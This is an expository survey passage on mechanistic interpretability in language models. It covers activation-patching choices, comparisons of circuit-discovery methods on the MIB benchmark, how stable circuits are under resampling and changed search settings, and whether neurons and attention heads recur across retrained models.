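The corrupted prompt largely defines the task, since patching can only detect units whose activations differ between the original and corrupted prompts. If the prompts are "13 + 25" and "13 + 48", a unit that responds to the plus sign will score zero however important it is. Changing the plus to a minus would reveal it. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends keeping the format and length the same, so that any change in the output comes from the altered information. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) favours replacing words with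 similar ones, and gives tentative evidence that some other forms of corruption put a model into abnormal states. It is worth trying several corrupted prompts, because no single one reveals every unit the task depends on.

Researchers must also decide what value replaces an activation. Zero needs no reference data but is usually more disruptive than an average. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that circuits had to keep more components to perform well under zero ablation than under mean ablation. An average preserves what all the prompts have in common, but it depends on which prompts are averaged. A value from the corrupted prompt is one the model actually produces, and it isolates the difference between the two prompts. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) adds a fourth option, a constant optimised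 to reduce the model's performance as little as possible. Corrupted-prompt values are usually the best choice when good prompt pairs exist. However, in two tiny transformers that implement known algorithms, ACDC did poorly with corrupted values and recovered one of the circuits perfectly with zeros.

The logit difference is a good default output measure because the effects of patches roughly add up in logits. Probabilities distort these effects. With only two possible answers, raising the logit difference from 0 to 2 increases the probability of the right answer from 50% to 88%, but raising it from 4 to 6 only increases it from 98.2% to 99.8%. Accuracy is cruder because it ignores any effect too small to change the answer. However, a unit that raises the logits of "Mary" and "John" equally scores zero on the logit difference. KL divergence takes every possible token into account and works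 for any task, but it can't be used with plain EAP because the divergence between the clean run and itself is at its minimum, where all gradients are zero.

The choice of unit affects how small a circuit can be. Whole components are quick to test, but a head may do several jobs, and edges can separate the ones that matter for a task. Many researchers have preferred learned features to neurons because they expected neuron circuits to be too large. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the size of a neuron circuit depends on which values in the MLP block are treated as neurons. The block computes its neurons' activations and then mixes them into an output vector, and earlier comparisons had often used the entries of that vector as "neurons". On subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, circuits made from the activations were about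 100 times smaller. With RelP, about 200 activations were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, which matched the number of learned features needed. The same neuron at two positions in the sentence counts as two units.

This undermines the usual reason for training a sparse autoencoder before looking for a circuit. Using neurons also avoids the autoencoder's reconstruction error, the part of an activation that its features fail to capture. Jafari and colleagues had reported a large advantage for features in Pythia-70M, where about 100 features explained most of the model's performance and 1,500 neurons explained only half. Their model was much smaller, and their neurons may have been entries of the output vector, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. Neuron circuits are still hard to read. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Arora and colleagues found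 257 high-scoring neurons and hand-picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions.

Averaging scores over examples, like averaging activity, can hide a unit whose values are positive on some prompts and negative on others. Taking absolute values before averaging would keep that unit, but would also keep units whose scores are just noise. A median limits the influence of a few extreme prompts, but misses a unit that matters only for a minority of prompts. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that in a 2025 competition on finding circuits, methods that combined several rankings or filtered out components with unstable effects did particularly well.

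Finally, researchers must choose where to cut off the ranking. Keeping a fixed number of edges makes circuits easy to compare, but it may exclude edges that one task needs and include edges that are irrelevant to another. A threshold on the score lets the circuit size vary. Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits that recovered at least 85% of the model's performance with 1–2% of its edges. They obtained more faithful circuits with a greedy search than by taking the top-scoring edges. They also ranked edges by absolute score, because keeping only the highest positive scores produces a circuit that performs better but omits edges that lower the full model's performance.

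### How the methods compare

The main standard comparison is the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduced. Its circuit track covers indirect object identification, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions, in four models from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 8B. To avoid depending on one cut-off, it measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model, and summarises the resulting curve in two ways:

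CPR = average faithfulness over all sizes (higher is better)

CMD = average distance of faithfulness from 1 (lower is better)

If a method's circuits had a faithfulness of 1.5 at half the sizes and 0.5 at the other half, its CPR would be 1.0, which looks perfect, but its CMD would be 0.5. CPR is better suited to finding units that help with a task, and CMD to describing everything the model does.

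In the original comparison, EAP-IG was the best method on average by both measures. Exact patching of edges did surprisingly badly in some cases, such as indirect object identification in Qwen2.5-0.5B, where its CMD was 0.49, compared with 0.02 for EAP-IG. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have run exact patching on too few examples, and that testing edges separately may not predict the effect of removing many together. Arora, Wu and colleagues later added RelP to the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

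| Method | Unit | Average CMD |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | Edge | 0.08 |
| RelP | Edge | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG | Edge | 0.10 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | Component | 0.41 |
| Attribution patching | Component | 0.45 |
| Random ranking | Edge | 0.74 |

The three edge methods score similarly, and plain EAP does as well as RelP. Whole components score poorly partly because the benchmark measures size by counting all of a component's outgoing edges whenever the component is included.

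Methods that learn a ranking by training have since overtaken these on the benchmark's leaderboard. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) introduced one called MAttr. At each training step, it picks a random circuit size, ablates the units that rank too low to fit, and adjusts the ranking to improve the circuit's answers. Its average score is 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up.

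That score is a CPR, so a value of 5.6 means the circuits typically favour the right answer far more strongly than the full model does. Such circuits are useful for finding units that promote an answer, but they do not describe the model faithfully. Vaidyanathan and colleagues developed JuntaLearner, a method that scores sets of components together to allow for backups. They found that it had a better CMD than MAttr's published circuits.

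The original comparison also left out ACDC. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared it with EAP-IG at equal circuit sizes in models with more than 160 million parameters. ACDC's circuits recovered 79–99% of the full model's accuracy, while EAP-IG's recovered 2–15%. EAP-IG is still a reasonable first choice when speed matters, but researchers should test a small circuit found with it directly for faithfulness before treating it as the model's mechanism.

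## Repeating the search on the same model

A circuit can be faithful and still depend on which prompts the researchers used. They can measure this dependence by drawing new prompts and repeating the whole search on the same model. Méloux and colleagues argue that a circuit is a statistical estimate and that researchers should therefore report its uncertainty.

### How small changes in scores alter a circuit

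EAP-IG and similar methods average each edge's scores over many examples and keep the edges that pass a cut-off. An edge is either in the circuit or out of it, so a tiny change in an average can change the result. Suppose a search keeps the two highest-scoring edges out of four:

| Edge | Average in sample 1 | Average in sample 2 |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Q | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| R | 0.50 | 0.52 |
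| S | 0.10 | 0.11 |

No average differs by more than 0.03, but the first circuit is {P, Q} and the second is {P, R}, so their Jaccard index is only 1/3.

How far an average moves between samples depends on how much the scores vary and on the number of examples, n:

standard error = standard deviation / √n

Méloux and colleagues measured how much an edge's effect varies between examples in GPT-2 Small by patching each edge exactly on each example. The standard deviation was often about half the mean. With EAP, the fast approximation, it often exceeded the mean, so the approximation adds noise to effects that already vary.

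If an edge's scores have a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error of their average is 0.05 with 100 examples, 0.016 with 1,000 and 0.005 with 10,000. Ranking Q and R reliably would take 10,000 examples, but 100 would be enough to put P and S on the correct side of the cut-off. A circuit's stability therefore depends on both how noisy the scores are and how many edges score close to the cut-off. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) found that repeated searches in vision transformers agreed more closely as the dataset grew.

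### Resampling the prompts

Méloux and colleagues tested how much circuits change in GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.2-1B and Meta's instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B. They used three tasks: indirect object identification, subject–verb agreement, and "greater-than", in which the model completes a range of years with a later year.

They repeated the EAP-IG search under three kinds of change. The first was the bootstrap, in which they drew 100 new samples with replacement, each as large as the original dataset. They also generated new datasets and, for two of the tasks, paraphrased the prompts. These are the mean Jaccard indices between pairs of circuits:

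| Task and model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 Small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Indirect object, Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Indirect object, Llama-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Greater-than, Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-than, Llama-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Agreement, GPT-2 Small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Agreement, Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
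| Agreement, Llama-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
| Average | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 |

The averages don't cover the same tasks, because the researchers considered the agreement prompts too simple to paraphrase. For the five rows with all three figures, the averages are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80.

Some of the circuits were so small that a single edge can change the Jaccard index substantially. With different search settings, the indirect-object circuits in Llama-Instruct had between 3 and 12 edges. Two six-edge circuits that share five edges have an index of 5/7, or 0.71, so replacing one edge lowers the index by almost 0.3. The perfect score for agreement in GPT-2 Small comes from a circuit with only one edge. The search did find the same edge every time, but that is little evidence about whether a larger circuit would repeat.

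Many of the circuits also failed to reproduce the model's answers. Under the bootstrap, the Llama circuits for agreement gave a different answer from the full model on 75–80% of examples, and those for indirect objects on 66–69%. Even a stable circuit is not a credible account of the model's mechanism if it disagrees with the model this often. The result for indirect objects in GPT-2 Small is more informative, because those circuits disagreed with the model on only 11% of examples. They had about 20 edges and an average index of 0.67, which is the index of two 20-edge circuits that share 16 edges. So even in this favourable case, about a fifth of the edges changed from one resample to the next.

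Circuits were more stable across new datasets than across bootstrap samples, which is odd. A bootstrap sample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples in the original, since some examples are drawn more than once and others not at all. The missing examples alone shouldn't produce such a large gap, because an average over a bootstrap sample varies about as much as an average over a fresh sample of the same size.

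Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts than individual edges are to sampling noise. Another possibility, which the error rates support, is that the runs differed in some other way, such as dataset size. For indirect objects in Llama, circuits disagreed with the model on 66% of examples under the bootstrap but only 15% with new datasets, a gap that resampling alone is unlikely to explain. The bootstrap results are good evidence that these particular searches were unstable, but the comparison between the three columns is much weaker evidence.

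### Changing the settings of the search

Small changes to the search method can alter the resulting circuit more than new prompts do. Méloux and colleagues ran seven versions of the search on the same data and compared each result with a "median" circuit computed from all seven. In Llama-Instruct, overlap with the median fell to 0.086 for one version on the greater-than task and to 0.071 for another on the indirect-object task. Judging by the circuits' sizes, the first version's circuit shared 3 of its 10 edges with a 28-edge median circuit, and the second's shared 1 of its 9 edges with a 6-edge one.

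The index can also be low when two searches find the same most important edges but keep different numbers of edges. In the original Llama model, one version of the search returned 448 edges for indirect objects. Its overlap with the seven-edge median circuit was 0.016, or 7/448, so the larger circuit contained all seven edges.

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) searched for the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 Small with 15,840 combinations of published settings, following a preregistered analysis plan. Of these combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. The median Jaccard index between two circuits was 0.04 and the mean was 0.14, while two random sets of 200 edges would score about 0.003.

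The circuits had anywhere from 10 to 10,000 edges. If one circuit is 25 times larger than another, their index can't exceed 0.04, even if the larger contains the smaller. By Mahale's counts, about 47% of all pairs differ in size by at least that much. The low median therefore results mostly from comparing circuits of very different sizes, and it doesn't show that searches for circuits of similar size find almost no edges in common.

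Mahale also found a disagreement that size can't explain. A program summarised each circuit in a short statement about which layers it mainly used. With size held fixed, the statements for two circuits differed 27% of the time, compared with 38% for random sets of edges. The searches found real structure, but an analyst who relied on just one could easily attribute the behaviour to the wrong part of the model.

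The experiment also helps separate the effects of settings and prompts. Statements that included circuit size as well as layers differed in 73.2% of pairs. Using the same evaluation measure reduced this to 59.4%, but using the same random sample of prompts reduced it only to 73.1%. For this model and task, resampling the prompts without varying the settings would miss most of the uncertainty.

Some edges recur under many settings. Méloux and colleagues compared 330 circuits for the greater-than task in GPT-2 Small and found that only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any of them. Fewer than ten edges appeared in more than 80% of the circuits. The most common, which runs from a late MLP block to the output, appeared in 92%. The edges that recur most often are better candidates for the model's mechanism than the full list from any one search.

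Edges that fail to replicate matter more for some purposes than for others. *CircuitSteer* (2026) built circuits in Gemma-2-2B from two samples of examples and used them to steer the model. The edge sets had a Jaccard index of 0.77 for toxic text and 0.58 for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users. But the corresponding steering vectors had cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.97, where 1 means they point in the same direction. Each vector averages over many features, so swapping a few edges makes little difference. That averaging doesn't help someone who wants to explain what a particular edge does.

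### A steadier score

Better scores can reduce the noise before it reaches the cut-off. Wu and colleagues developed CEAP, short for conductance-based edge attribution patching, to correct an error in EAP-IG. Both methods take gradients at steps between the corrupted and clean inputs, but they combine them differently:

EAP-IG score = total change in activation × average gradient

CEAP score = Σ (change in activation during a step × gradient at that step)

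EAP-IG gives every step the same weight, even if the activation changes a lot during one step and hardly at all during another. An example adapted from the paper shows why this matters. Suppose an edge's activation changes as follows:

| Step | Change in activation | Gradient | Change × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |

The first edge has a true effect of 2/3, and CEAP scores it correctly. EAP-IG multiplies the total change of 5/3 by the average gradient of 2/3 and gets 10/9, or about 1.11. If a second edge changes steadily and has a true effect of 1, both methods score it correctly, so EAP-IG ranks the first edge above the second even though the second has the larger effect.

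Wu and colleagues prove that this can't happen with CEAP when the output is a sum of separate branches. But some branches in a real transformer also feed into others, so the proof doesn't guarantee the right order in a transformer.

They tested whether CEAP is steadier than EAP-IG in four models, from GPT-2 Small to the 2.8-billion-parameter version of Pythia. Across four samples of 1,000 prompts for each task, CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more. Both methods used 200 steps, so the advantage didn't come from measuring the path more finely. CEAP is a good choice for reducing sampling variation, but its circuits were not consistently more faithful, so a steadier circuit isn't necessarily a better description of the model.

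### Different circuits for different templates

Averaging can hide more fundamental variation. Wu and colleagues used CEAP to find a separate circuit in GPT-2 Small for each of 1,000 subject–verb agreement prompts written in different templates. The circuits fell into two clear groups according to template, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them.

The average of 0.799 that Méloux and colleagues found for paraphrases doesn't necessarily contradict this, because it leaves out subject–verb agreement, the task with the near-zero overlap. The agreement templates also differ more than paraphrases normally do. The verb must agree with the first noun in "The books from the shops" but with the second in "The teachers the parent", as in "The teachers the parent likes". A model might handle these in different ways.

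Another difference is that Wu and colleagues compared circuits for single prompts, while Méloux and colleagues compared circuits averaged over whole datasets. Suppose a model uses edges {1, 2, 3} for one template and {4, 5, 6} for another. A dataset with equal numbers of both would give {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6}, and so would every large new sample with the same mix. The dataset circuits would have a Jaccard index of 1, even though the two templates share no edges. A stable average is therefore no evidence that the model handles every prompt in the same way.

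Circuit size may also affect how much the results of repeated searches overlap. The circuits of Méloux and colleagues often had fewer than 30 edges, while two agreement circuits that Wu and colleagues describe in detail had 712 and 754. Different wordings could share a few strong edges but differ in hundreds of weaker ones.

Because the circuits split by template, Wu and colleagues doubt that a task has a single mechanism. The split supports a narrower claim, that a circuit found with one set of templates may not describe how the model handles another. The dataset's 30 templates, counting singular and plural versions separately, formed only two clear groups, so a few mechanisms might cover many wordings. Templates also mattered less in some other models. In two small models for computer code, circuits for different templates had average Jaccard indices of 0.37 to 0.42, compared with about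 0.03 for two random sets of the same size. Related models with mostly zero weights, which researchers had hoped would have simpler circuits, still used different circuits for different templates.

### Keeping only the edges that recur

Another remedy is to run many searches and keep only the edges that recur across them. *CIRCUS* (2026) varies the pruning settings and keeps the edges that survive every time. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) varies the data instead and offers a mathematical guarantee about the result.

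Their method deletes each example with a fixed probability, runs an ordinary search on what is left, and repeats this 1,000 times. With a threshold of 90%, it certifies an edge as in the circuit if the edge appears in more than 90% of the runs, and as out if it is absent from more than 90%. The method abstains on all other edges and leaves them out of the circuit.

The guarantee follows from the random deletions. Suppose someone replaces r examples in the original dataset. A run can only change if at least one of the r examples survives the deletion, so the change alters an edge's share of the votes by at most

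1 − (deletion probability)^r

With a deletion probability of 0.95 and nine replaced examples, the chance that a run keeps at least one of them is 1 − 0.95⁹, or about 0.37. An edge with more than 90% of the votes would therefore still have more than 53%. With ten replacements, it could fall just below half, so the guarantee covers up to nine. It also covers added or removed examples. Because the method estimates the votes from a finite number of runs, the guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence.

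Anani and colleagues describe the certified circuit as unchanged by such edits, but the proof allows an edge to lose its certification. An edge that falls from 90% to 53% still has a majority but no longer passes the threshold, so a new analysis would abstain on it. The guarantee does rule out a switch from certified in to certified out.

Most of the tests used image classifiers. For ResNet-101, the certified circuits kept 34% of the units and identified 95% of images correctly, while ordinary circuits kept 70% and identified 83%. But each circuit was tested only on images from its own class, so one that was biased towards that class would also score well. The full model scored 78%, so these circuits are better at recognising the class than at reproducing what the model does.

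Anani and colleagues also tested GPT-2 Small. On greater-than, the certified circuit needed 1% of the edges for perfect accuracy, compared with 4% for EAP-IG. On indirect objects, it needed 13%, compared with 30% for EAP-IG. These results are promising, but the strongest guarantees came from very small samples. On greater-than, each run deleted each of 100 prompts with probability 0.99, so runs kept one prompt on average and about 37% of them would keep none. Such a circuit can tolerate 50 changes to the dataset largely because each run uses so little of it.

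When the researchers repeated the procedure 40 times on image classes, using the same images but different random deletions, the circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.97. This shows that 1,000 runs are enough for a stable vote, but it doesn't show that new images would give the same circuit. The guarantee also covers only limited changes in the data. It doesn't cover a different scoring method or a newly trained model, and it doesn't show that the circuit is correct.

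### When more data won't help

Sampling noise shrinks as the dataset grows, but several circuits may fit a model's behaviour equally well even with unlimited data. Researchers call this non-identifiability.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest demonstration, using a network small enough to check every possible circuit. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and was trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The search found 85 different circuits that each got every answer right. XOR has only four pairs of inputs, so more examples could not settle which circuit was correct. Each circuit could also be interpreted as logic gates in 536 ways on average.

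The median number of explanations rose from 38 in networks with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 in networks with five. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number, at least up to four functions. Language models are far larger than these networks but also learn far more tasks, so it is hard to predict from this experiment how many explanations they would allow. The test only required a circuit to give the right answers. A stricter test, such as requiring that the parts outside the circuit have no effect on the full model, would probably rule out some of the 85 circuits.

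There is some evidence of the same problem in language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports different but interchangeable circuits in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found that alternative sets of neurons are common when a model is unsure of its answer and less common when it is confident. The circuits in Mahale's experiment, however, were not interchangeable, because they tended to get different examples right.

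Resampling is a poor test for non-identifiability. Suppose edges X and Y carry the same information and the model needs only one of them. If a method gives X an average score of 0.51 and Y 0.49, every large sample will produce a circuit with X. The Jaccard index will approach 1, although a circuit with Y would be just as faithful. Resampling can also make one circuit look like several. In GPT-2 Small, the bootstrap overlaps sometimes clustered around several values, as they would if the search switched between distinct circuits, but Méloux and colleagues point out that a few borderline edges could produce the same pattern.

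A more direct test is to rerun the search without some or all of the edges in the first circuit. If the second circuit is equally faithful on new prompts, the first is not unique. If the search fails, there may still be an alternative that the method couldn't find.

### A procedure for resampling

A researcher with a circuit from a gradient-based method such as EAP-IG or CEAP can check its stability as follows:

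1. Choose the templates, corrupted prompts, scoring method and circuit size before looking at any results. Set some prompts aside for testing.
2. Score every edge on each of the n remaining prompts and save the scores. Resampling then only requires new averages, not new runs of the model.
3. Draw n prompts with replacement, average their scores and select a circuit. Repeat this at least 100 times.
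4. Calculate the Jaccard index for every pair of circuits. With 100 circuits there are 4,950 pairs. Report the mean and the spread, together with the circuit size and the overlap expected by chance. For two random circuits of k edges in a model with E edges, that is about k / (2E − k).
5. Record how often each edge appears. *Seeing Through Circuits* calls edges stable above 90%, borderline from 50% to 90%, and unstable below 50%. It is also worth checking whether an edge's average score changes sign between resamples, which *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) treats as a possible sign of noise.
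6. Measure faithfulness on the prompts set aside, both for the original circuit and for one with only the stable edges.
7. Repeat the procedure with more prompts, then separately for each template and with other reasonable settings. If the overlap rises with more prompts, sampling noise was part of the problem. Keep the results for templates and settings apart from the bootstrap figure, because more data won't remove those differences.

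Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its mean Jaccard index is above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap resamples, and they say this guideline needs wider discussion. Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.8 share about 89% of their edges. If each has fewer than nine edges, replacing just one puts the index below 0.8, so the threshold is much harder to interpret for very small circuits. Of the eight combinations of model and task in their bootstrap results, only the one-edge circuit in GPT-2 Small passed. A researcher whose circuit doesn't meet the threshold can still report the edges that appear in nearly every resample, along with how faithful those edges are on their own.

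## Repeating the search on retrained and different models

A circuit that appears in every resample may still be specific to the trained model it came from. To check, researchers look for the same circuit in a different model or in the same architecture retrained from a new seed. Some disagreement will come from the search itself, which can return different circuits even for a single model. To measure agreement, researchers must first decide which unit in one model corresponds to which unit in the other.

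### Why unit numbers don't carry over

The order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary. Suppose a layer's output is 2 × neuron 1 + 5 × neuron 2. If the two neurons swap places and their weights move with them, the output stays the same for every input. The order of the attention heads in a layer is arbitrary too. GPT-2 Small has 12 heads per layer, which can be arranged in about 479 million equivalent orders, and training from a new seed could produce any of them. A Jaccard index calculated from unit numbers could therefore be close to chance even if both models contained the same heads.

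Researchers instead match units by how they behave on the same text. For neurons, they usually correlate activations. If one neuron's activations on four tokens are 0, 4, 0 and 2, and a neuron in another model has 1, 9, 1 and 5 on the same tokens, their correlation is 1, because each value in the second set is twice the matching value in the first, plus one. For attention heads, researchers can compare attention patterns, which are tables of how much attention each token gives to itself and to every earlier token. These tables have the same layout in any two models that split text into the same tokens.

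The matching rule also matters. Suppose heads A and B in one model have these similarities to heads X and Y in another:

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.1 |

If each head is paired with its best match, A and B both pair with X, and the average similarity is 0.85. If every head must have a different partner, the best arrangement pairs A with Y and B with X, and the average is 0.55. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best one-to-one arrangement efficiently.

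### Individual neurons

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, ran five copies of GPT-2 Medium, each trained from a different seed, on 100 million tokens. For each neuron in one copy, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the other four. They then subtracted a baseline and averaged over the four copies:

excess correlation = average of (highest correlation with a neuron − highest correlation with a random mixture of neurons)

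Each mixture is a random weighted sum of all the neurons in a layer. If the copies held the same information but spread it arbitrarily over their neurons, real neurons would match no better than mixtures. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5.

Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons passed, or about 1.3%. The share was similar in Pythia-160M and 4.2% in GPT-2 Small. Neurons with a close counterpart in one copy usually had one in all of them. Many had an obvious meaning, such as a particular word, a position in the text or a medical context. For 18 of the 26 letters, a universal neuron responded to that letter and to tokens beginning with it.

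Most individual neurons did not replicate across seeds, but some broader patterns were much more consistent. In all five copies of GPT-2 Medium, neurons that make a specific group of tokens more likely became increasingly common after the network's halfway point, and neurons that make such a group less likely, called suppression neurons, became dominant in the last layers.

The 1–5% figure doesn't measure how much of a task-specific pattern would recur, because the correlation covers everything a neuron does on general text. Two neurons could have the same function in arithmetic addition but respond differently to other text, and their overall correlation would then be low. Several neurons in one model could also together perform a function that a single neuron performs in another.

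Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed universal neurons through the training of five copies of GPT-2 Small. They used 5 million tokens and three thresholds for excess correlation. These are the percentages of neurons that passed:

| Threshold | 100,000 steps | 200,000 steps | 300,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 9.6 | 11.0 | 11.3 |
| 0.5 | 4.7 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
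| 0.6 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

Most universal neurons had formed by a quarter of the way through training, and over 80% of them were still universal at later checkpoints. But moving the threshold by 0.1 roughly halves or doubles the count, so the figure of 5% of neurons being universal depends largely on the choice of threshold.

Nandan and colleagues also set neurons to zero and measured how the model's predictions changed. Removing the universal neurons changed the predictions substantially, with the largest effect in the first layer. They report that removing all the non-universal neurons made little difference, which would mean GPT-2 Small can do without about 95% of its MLP neurons. That is hard to believe and needs an independent check before anyone relies on it. The narrower finding that universal neurons matter more than average is plausible. But Gurnee and colleagues found that these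 neurons tend to have unusually large weights, so a better control would be non-universal neurons with equally large weights.

### Attention heads

Circuits for language tasks often consist largely of attention heads, so the stability of heads matters more directly. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) measured it by training 1,210 models in 26 configurations, which varied in the number of layers and heads, the training algorithm, and whether the model had MLP blocks. They trained 24 small configurations, with 2, 4 or 8 layers, 50 times each, and two versions of the 12-layer GPT-2 Small 5 times each.

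To score a head, they chose one copy of the model as a reference and compared it with every other copy on 100 prompts:

1. For each head in the same layer of the other copy, calculate the cosine similarity between the two attention patterns on each prompt, and average over the prompts.
2. Keep the highest of these averages.
3. Repeat for all the other copies and average the results.

In symbols, with N copies and s(h, j) as the average similarity between heads h and j:

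stability of h = (1 / (N − 1)) × Σ over the other copies of [max over j of s(h, j)]

If a head's best matches in three other copies score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, for example, its stability is 0.7.

Heads in the middle layers were the least stable. In an 8-layer model with 8 heads per layer, the average stability score was about 1.0 in layer 1 and about 0.70 in layer 5. The gap between the most and least stable layers was wider in deeper models. When Bali and colleagues let a head match heads in any layer of the other copy, scores rose only slightly. Most heads' best matches were still at a similar depth, although those for middle-layer heads were spread over neighbouring layers.

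Weight decay, which shrinks a model's weights slightly at every training step, made heads noticeably more stable in the deeper models and barely changed how well those models predicted text. Bali and colleagues tested it because layers with large query weights, which help determine where a head attends, tended to be less stable. The correlation between query weight size and stability ranged from −0.03 to −0.96 across the 18 configurations with at least four layers. It is uninformative for two-layer models because a correlation between two points is always 1 or −1.

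They also removed heads one at a time and found that, in later layers, the less stable heads tended to matter more for predicting text. If this is right, some of the most important heads are the hardest to find again in another copy. But the correlations within layers were small and noisy, so the evidence is fairly weak.

### Whether the stability scores are too high

Taking the best match raises the score even when no true counterpart exists. Suppose the similarity between unrelated heads is normally distributed with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1. The best of 8 unrelated heads will score about 0.64 on average, and the best of 16 about 0.68.

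Attention patterns also share some structure regardless of what the heads do. A token can't attend to later tokens, so the first token always gives all its attention to itself. A head that always attends to the current token and one that always attends to the previous token will therefore agree only on the first token, which gives them a similarity of 0.2 on a five-token prompt and 0.02 on a 50-token prompt. Bali and colleagues found that stability falls sharply as prompts get longer, which they attribute to more varied interactions between tokens. The shrinking effect of the first token could account for part of the fall.

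A bigger problem is that many heads attend mostly to the first token when the input contains nothing they respond to. Gurnee and colleagues found that a typical head in GPT-2 Medium produces a very small output when it attends there, so doing so almost turns the head off. Suppose that, for some later token, one head puts 90% of its attention on the first token and 10% on the previous word, while another puts 90% on the first token and 10% on a comma. Their similarity for that token is 0.81 / 0.82, or about 0.99, even though the informative parts of their attention fall on different tokens.

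Bali and colleagues report no chance level for their scores, though another of their results suggests that it would matter. Heads in the early and late layers resemble others in the same layer more than middle-layer heads do. An early head therefore has many near-equivalents to match with, so a score of 1.0 in layer 1 is weaker evidence of a true counterpart than it seems. The benefit of weight decay could also be partly an artefact, because smaller query weights tend to spread attention more evenly, which would make all attention patterns more alike.

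The finding that middle-layer heads are unstable still holds despite these problems, because they all raise scores. A head that scores 0.70 probably has a worse match than that. To measure stability, researchers could take each head's score and subtract its best score against heads that shouldn't correspond to it, much as Gurnee and colleagues did with random mixtures. They would also need to compare what the heads write to the residual stream, because two heads can attend to the same token and copy different information from it.

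The residual stream was more stable than the heads in every comparison Bali and colleagues report. They measured it with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how similar pairs of inputs are in one model with how similar the same pairs are in the other, and doesn't require matching units. The greater stability would make sense if different heads add up to a similar total, but CKA values and best-match cosines aren't on the same scale. CKA can also be high for models from separate families. *FNF* reports 0.86 between Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and GLM4-9B. A high value is evidence that two models organise their inputs in similar ways, but they could still compute their answers differently.

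### When heads form and where

Few language models have been trained more than once, because retraining is expensive. *Pythia* (2023) describes a family of open models, each trained once, and puts the cost of training with 25 random seeds at about $10 million. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 training runs, for a total of ten at each of five sizes up to 410 million parameters. Performance, internal representations and the course of training were largely stable across runs.

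*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) studied previous-token heads, which attend to the token just before the current one, in models of four of these sizes, with nine seeds per size. Trott scored each head by the average share of its attention that went to that token in English stories. In nearly every copy, the highest score rose sharply at around 1,000 training steps, after the model had seen about 2 billion of its 300 billion training tokens. Larger models developed these heads slightly earlier and more strongly.

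The curves of the highest score over training had an average correlation of 0.99 between copies of the same size and 0.95 between sizes. Any two curves that stay flat and then rise at about the same time will correlate strongly, so these figures are less impressive than they seem. They still show that the models shared similar timing, when the rise could have come at any point in training.

The heads' locations varied more. In Pythia-14M, which has six layers, the strongest previous-token head was usually in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed. The key heads for ambiguous words in *Start Making Sense(s)* were also in layer 3 in about half the seeds and layer 4 in the rest, but they formed between training steps 1,000 and 2,000 in either case. The two results may not be independent, because the clue to the meaning in the test sentences always comes just before the ambiguous word, as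 in "marinated lamb". One of the two main heads in the standard copy attended mostly to whatever word came before.

Trott proposes five ways in which a mechanism could correspond between models. For a previous-token head, they lead to these questions:

| Kind of correspondence | Question |
|---|---|
| Functional | Does each model have a head that does this job? |
| Developmental | Does the head form at the same point in training? |
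| Positional | Is it in the same layer, or at the same relative depth? |
| Relational | Does it work with the same kinds of components? |
| Configurational | Do its weights or activations have a similar geometry? |

Trott treats functional correspondence as the minimum for calling two mechanisms the same, and other kinds of correspondence as further evidence. Induction heads correspond across models in several of these ways. They appear in models of many sizes, form at similar points in training and tend to sit at similar relative depths. They also work with previous-token heads in every model, because an induction head needs to know which token came before each earlier token. Trott measured only where heads attend and didn't remove any, so the experiment can't show that the matching heads do the same job.

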